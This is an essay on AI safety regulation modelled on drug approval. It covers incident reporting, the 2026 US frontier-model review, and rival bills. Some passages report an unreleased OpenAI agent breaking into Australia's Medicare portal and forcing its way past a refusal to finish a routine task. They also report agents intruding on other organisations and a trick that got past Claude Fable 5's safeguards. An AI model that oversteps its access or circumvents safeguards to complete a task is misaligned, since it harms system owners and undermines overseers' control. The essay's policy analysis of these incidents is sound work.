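| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
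| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a reasonable explanation for a few days, but OpenAI took 29 days, nearly twice California's limit and almost six times the European limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could have sent a short first report noting that the facts were still uncertain, as is common in first reports about drugs.

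However, probably none of these rules applied. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California. New York's law was not yet in force. The European rules cover models on the EU market, and this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Like approval before sale, monitoring after release misses harm that happens during a company's own tests.

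A deadline would also not have shortened the first 54 days, because it runs from when the company finds out about an incident. OpenAI found the break-in only by searching back through billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. This was much like a Sentinel search, and it worked, but a regulator would want companies to run such searches routinely.

The Australian government was slow as well. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Once Services Australia knew, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Keeping a flaw quiet until it is fixed can be reasonable, but the company and the victim may both prefer to stay silent for longer, so reports should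 also go to a regulator that can publish them. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Who would notice and report

Drug surveillance relies on doctors and pharmacists, who know what their patients take, see them again and have the training to suspect a side effect. AI has nobody in that position. A user may not realise that an answer was wrong, and the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may not know that AI was involved. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, which would at least give ordinary people a way to report problems they notice.

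Users can be good at noticing a change that affects all of them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and people soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. The company began reversing the update three days after releasing it.

No drug company could replace every patient's pills that quickly. A company that hosts a model can also count its users and search its records for similar failures, so it can calculate how often they occur, which the FDA's reports do not show for side effects. In these respects, monitoring a hosted model should be easier than monitoring a drug, provided that the company searches for failures and somebody outside can check its findings. A downloaded model lacks these advantages because the developer cannot see its failures and an order to withdraw it would not remove existing copies.

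Carpenter and Ezell point out that reports about AI are also harder to combine than reports about a drug, because two users of the same model may have modified it differently. A useful report would therefore have to record the model's exact version, tools and safeguards. Without those details, a reader might take the Medicare break-in as evidence about the public version of ChatGPT, although it mostly isn't.

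### Learning before the first disaster

The FDA learns from harm that has already happened. This is tolerable for most drugs because the harm comes one patient at a time and the agency can act before it grows. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this approach may not work for the worst AI risks, since the first severe harm could create conditions that are hard to escape.

In aviation, pilots and other staff can report near misses to a system run by NASA, and in return they get some protection from penalties. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares this system with ten others. It recommends that AI incident reports be mandatory at first only for narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary otherwise, because of the risk that broader duties would flood the regulator with trivial reports.

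That worry is justified, but a reporting duty can be narrow without depending on damage. A law could require a report whenever a developer's agent enters someone else's computer system without permission, even if it does nothing there. Such events are easy to define and still fairly rare. The Australian government classed the Medicare break-in as "low impact", so a rule based on severity would not have required a report. Yet the break-in showed that an agent would force its way past a refusal in order to finish a routine task.

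Near misses give warning only of dangers that first appear on a small scale. AI agents have broken into several organisations without causing a catastrophe, and developers learned something from each case about how to contain the next agent. Someone using a model to make a pandemic virus might give no such warning, because a failed attempt in a private laboratory would leave nothing for anyone else to report.

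## The 2026 American review of frontier models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could quickly find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for decades. The danger was clear without a disaster, because criminals with such a model could attack banks and hospitals before anyone fixed the flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, and the Trump administration began to discuss checking later models before release. The United States then made its first attempt at something like drug approval for frontier models.

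### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

According to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, the plan became public on 4 May, when the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group of officials and executives to design the checks. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, would help oversee the reviews. A bad review would not necessarily stop a release.

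Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, went much further on Fox Business. He said an executive order might make risky models go through a process so that they were "released in the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026).

Hassett overstated the drug standard, since the FDA weighs benefits against risks rather than requiring proof of safety. Other White House officials didn't want the comparison. According to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, subtly walked the remark back by promising to empower innovators rather than bureaucracy. Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

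President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

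The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to those partners, not when it plans to release it publicly. Partners can then use the model to fix their software before attackers get access to the model. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological virus would not be covered.

Section 3(c) rules out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under a later clause, common in executive orders, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer can't sue to hold officials to the 30 days.

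The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. Keeping details of many companies' models in one place would also attract hackers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Officials first stopped a model before they had finished the framework, using export law instead. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no practical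 way to exclude only foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen this method used to find a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

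The South African news site TechCentral adds that researchers at Amazon discovered the method and that in one case the model wrote code to exploit a flaw. That sounds more serious than Anthropic's account, although both could be true. The government published no technical assessment that would let outsiders judge the two accounts.

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because every known safeguard fails against some narrow trick. This is probably right, and it shows that the industry is far from being able to prove a model safe. The company also said it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government before launch, but taking part in a voluntary review did not protect it.

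The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Fable came back with tighter limits and routed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI meanwhile delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that only approved users could use the model for two weeks. By August the government's access list included about 100 organisations, and nobody had published how they got on it.

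Drug law also has an emergency power, which lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard. The secretary must then offer the company a prompt hearing. A secretary has used this power only once, in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Patients had about three months to change treatment, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning. The secretary explained his reasons in public, and a federal court heard and rejected a challenge to the suspension.

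### The unpublished framework

Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reports that three days before the 1 August deadline it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and De Mooy reports that the White House intended to keep it secret. In September a coalition from the left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had already read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

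The table compares what outsiders know about it with the FDA's procedure.

| Feature | FDA drug approval | Frontier model review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | An executive order for the voluntary review; export control law for the June suspension |
| Published criteria | Yes, in law, regulations and guidance | No. The benchmark is classified and the framework is secret |
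| Burden of proof | The company must show that the drug works and is safe enough | Unstated. In June, Anthropic had to talk the government out of a restriction |
| Time limit | A target of 6 to 10 months; the drug stays off the market until the FDA decides | Up to 30 days; no public rule on what happens afterwards |
| Reasons | A letter to the company lists what is wrong with the application | The order requires none, and the June letter gave no details |
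| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then a federal appeals court | The order provides none |

The last row is worse for developers than it looks, because the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review of government agencies. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional, but it would have to sue its own regulator while its product was switched off.

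Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A public list of the attacks in the benchmark would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on the benchmark. De Mooy accepts this but points out that export rules for encryption publicly stated the regulated key lengths, while the government kept its own methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified.

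She also wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Congress abandoned that default for drugs in 1962. For AI, it is easier to defend for hosted models than for models with open weights.

### Too much power or too little

Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the White House has created something worse. A formal agency would at least have to tie its decisions to specific risks, give reasons in public and answer to Congress, whereas an informal one can punish a company it dislikes without explaining why. He calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and expects companies that refuse the voluntary tests to face retaliation.

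The evidence for retaliation is weak, because Anthropic had cooperated. But that cooperation arguably strengthens his case. A drug company that gets approval can sell the drug and plan around it, whereas Anthropic submitted to testing and lost its product anyway. Developers face much of the burden of a licence without its security. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, warned that the government could now use export controls against "any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient", and nothing in the June order prevents this.

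Other critics think the review is too weak. Before the order existed, Hatheway argued that a review without consequences is not oversight, and that executives should not help design the inspection of their own companies. She also doubts that the government can find independent inspectors, because nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go to the private sector. She proposes funding laboratories at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power, to test models and publish the results.

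The recent history of the government's civilian testing centre supports her. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had about 30 staff and had completed 40 evaluations. It had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had just added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A think tank aligned with President Trump called it "chronically underfunded" and wanted Congress to give it $50–100 million a year.

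By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had stopped publishing its findings, and the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The FDA spends more than $2 billion a year on human drugs alone. Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre money and attention, but that closeness could also make it harder for staff to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous.

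The NSA, which has the leading role under the order, has far more money and knows a great deal about hacking. But it publishes very little, and it has its own interest in the flaws that models find because it breaks into foreign computers.

These two criticisms are more compatible than the critics' politics suggest. A discretionary review can treat one company harshly and fail to restrain another. It also doesn't cover what developers do before they share a model, including internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

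### The administration's case

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and keep the United States ahead in AI. In the order, the president credits America's lead to its inventive industry and its refusal to overregulate. Besides having models inspected, the order directs officials to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

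The strongest part of the case for review is that defenders can use a hacking model to repair their systems before its release, so the wait itself reduces the harm. This has no close parallel in drug law, where patients wait while the FDA learns about the drug. Thirty days will not be enough to fix every flaw, but defenders can fix the worst ones first.

*Out of Control* makes the wider argument against approval, contrasting the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to reach the market with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". The comparison is a little unfair, since most of those years go into research and trials, and the FDA's own review takes 6 to 10 months. But a review of that length would still take up between 40 and 100 per cent of such a model's life. Thirty days would take up 7 to 10 per cent, and less if the developer spent them on work it had to do anyway.

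The blog also argues that requiring permission for a machine that produces text looks like an unconstitutional restraint on speech. American courts have not settled this for AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption code was such a restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. An approval law would be easier to defend in court if it covered only what a model can do to computers or help people build, and not the opinions the model expresses.

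David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that overregulation could make the country lose its lead. He wants one national rulebook instead of separate state laws. The closest thing to such a rulebook for releasing frontier models is the framework officials finished in August, but most developers have not been able to read it. Without access to the framework, a startup can't comply with it, and a large company can't use it to show that officials have treated the company unfairly.

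### Rival designs

Company leaders and members of Congress proposed several replacements. They disagree mainly about who should be able to block a model's release and how much the blocking party would have to prove first.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a model | Ground for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's aviation-style agency (June) | Qualified third parties | A federal agency | Unacceptable risk |
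| Hassabis's standards body (July) | The body itself, with money from the AI companies | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass before entering the US market | Failing the body's tests |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Independent assessors | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Nobody, before release | The Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident |
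| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| American AI Security Act (November) | The NSA | The government, if the developer has not followed the NSA's recommendations | Help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |

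Amodei made his proposal two days before the government suspended his company's models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI advances extremely fast while political institutions move very slowly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the June order to go further, with compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to The Decoder, he took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model because aircraft must pass technical inspections before they carry passengers.

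Aviation regulation suits a general-purpose product better than drug regulation does. The FAA certifies that an aircraft is fit to fly and doesn't judge whether each trip is worth taking, so an AI regulator that copied it would not have to weigh the benefits of every use. The FAA is also a better model for withdrawing a product. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after the second crash, and lifted the ban 20 months later. Before lifting it, the FAA published the changes that Boeing had to make, whereas Anthropic had no such list in June.

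Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. Hassabis's version would have a board with an independent majority. Developers would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model sold in the United States would have to pass them, whether open or closed, American or foreign. Startups and academic systems would be exempt.

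He chose this design partly for speed, since he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year and thought human-level AI was probably only a few years away. A private body can also pay technical experts more than a government office can. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. After June, they had an obvious reason to want both published tests and an orderly way to fix flaws found after release.

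But FINRA's power comes from compulsion. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues that international financial bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. FINRA can also offend any one of its more than 3,000 member firms without endangering its funding, which a body funded by five or six AI companies could not do. Even so, FINRA missed chances to expose the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, as its own review found in 2009.

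TechCentral also notes that the plan does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. It adds that the plan leaves the government's export control powers in place, so officials could still use them as they did in June.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors say they want oversight of the few companies that matter and clear rules for them, without a patchwork of state laws. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.

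Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, even though it came two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that incident. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured tests, while the break-in involved an unreleased model in a test.

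The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, comes closest to making the June order compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, as drug companies could with new drugs before 1962. Gottheimer argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the reviews instead.

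In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. As Business Today describes it, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could stop the model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, DC. No other agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use, which would seem to rule out a repeat of the June suspension. The bill would also override some state laws.

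A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the draft follows a framework the company had been promoting since June, according to *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. After June, it is easy to see the case for having a judge decide, because a judge would have to hear both sides and explain the decision. Courts can also act within hours in an emergency.

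The rule's threshold is too high. Business Today notes that none of the year's incidents caused catastrophic casualties or damage on that scale. The danger would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and the government would have to prove all of this, whereas drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because the company's evidence was poor. She could not have shown a judge that the drug was about to injure more than 50 people. Tests of AI models leave at least as much doubt as the evidence she reviewed, so a rule like this would mostly let doubtful models through.

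The draft is also milder than what Amodei has asked for in his essays. In November he wanted regulators to be able to block a model whose abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, and he did not mention imminent disaster as a condition. Anthropic may have written the bill to suit the Congress sitting in October, but any company that drafts its own regulation invites suspicion that it has made the rules easy on itself.

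### The position in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force, which began a 120-day work programme in October and told the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, officials and the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on dates for its voluntary controls, under which each company was to have an outside auditor by the end of the month (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

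The elections of 3 November changed the prospects for a law. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would let states keep stricter laws, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build its successors. Lieu wanted his shutdown bill passed before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

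The new Congress can also investigate what happened in 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask how independent the testing centre is and which evaluations it still does. Subpoenas may therefore reveal more about the review than the administration has published.

Passing a law that requires review is harder, because President Trump can veto it and his administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. With about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need the votes of roughly 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.
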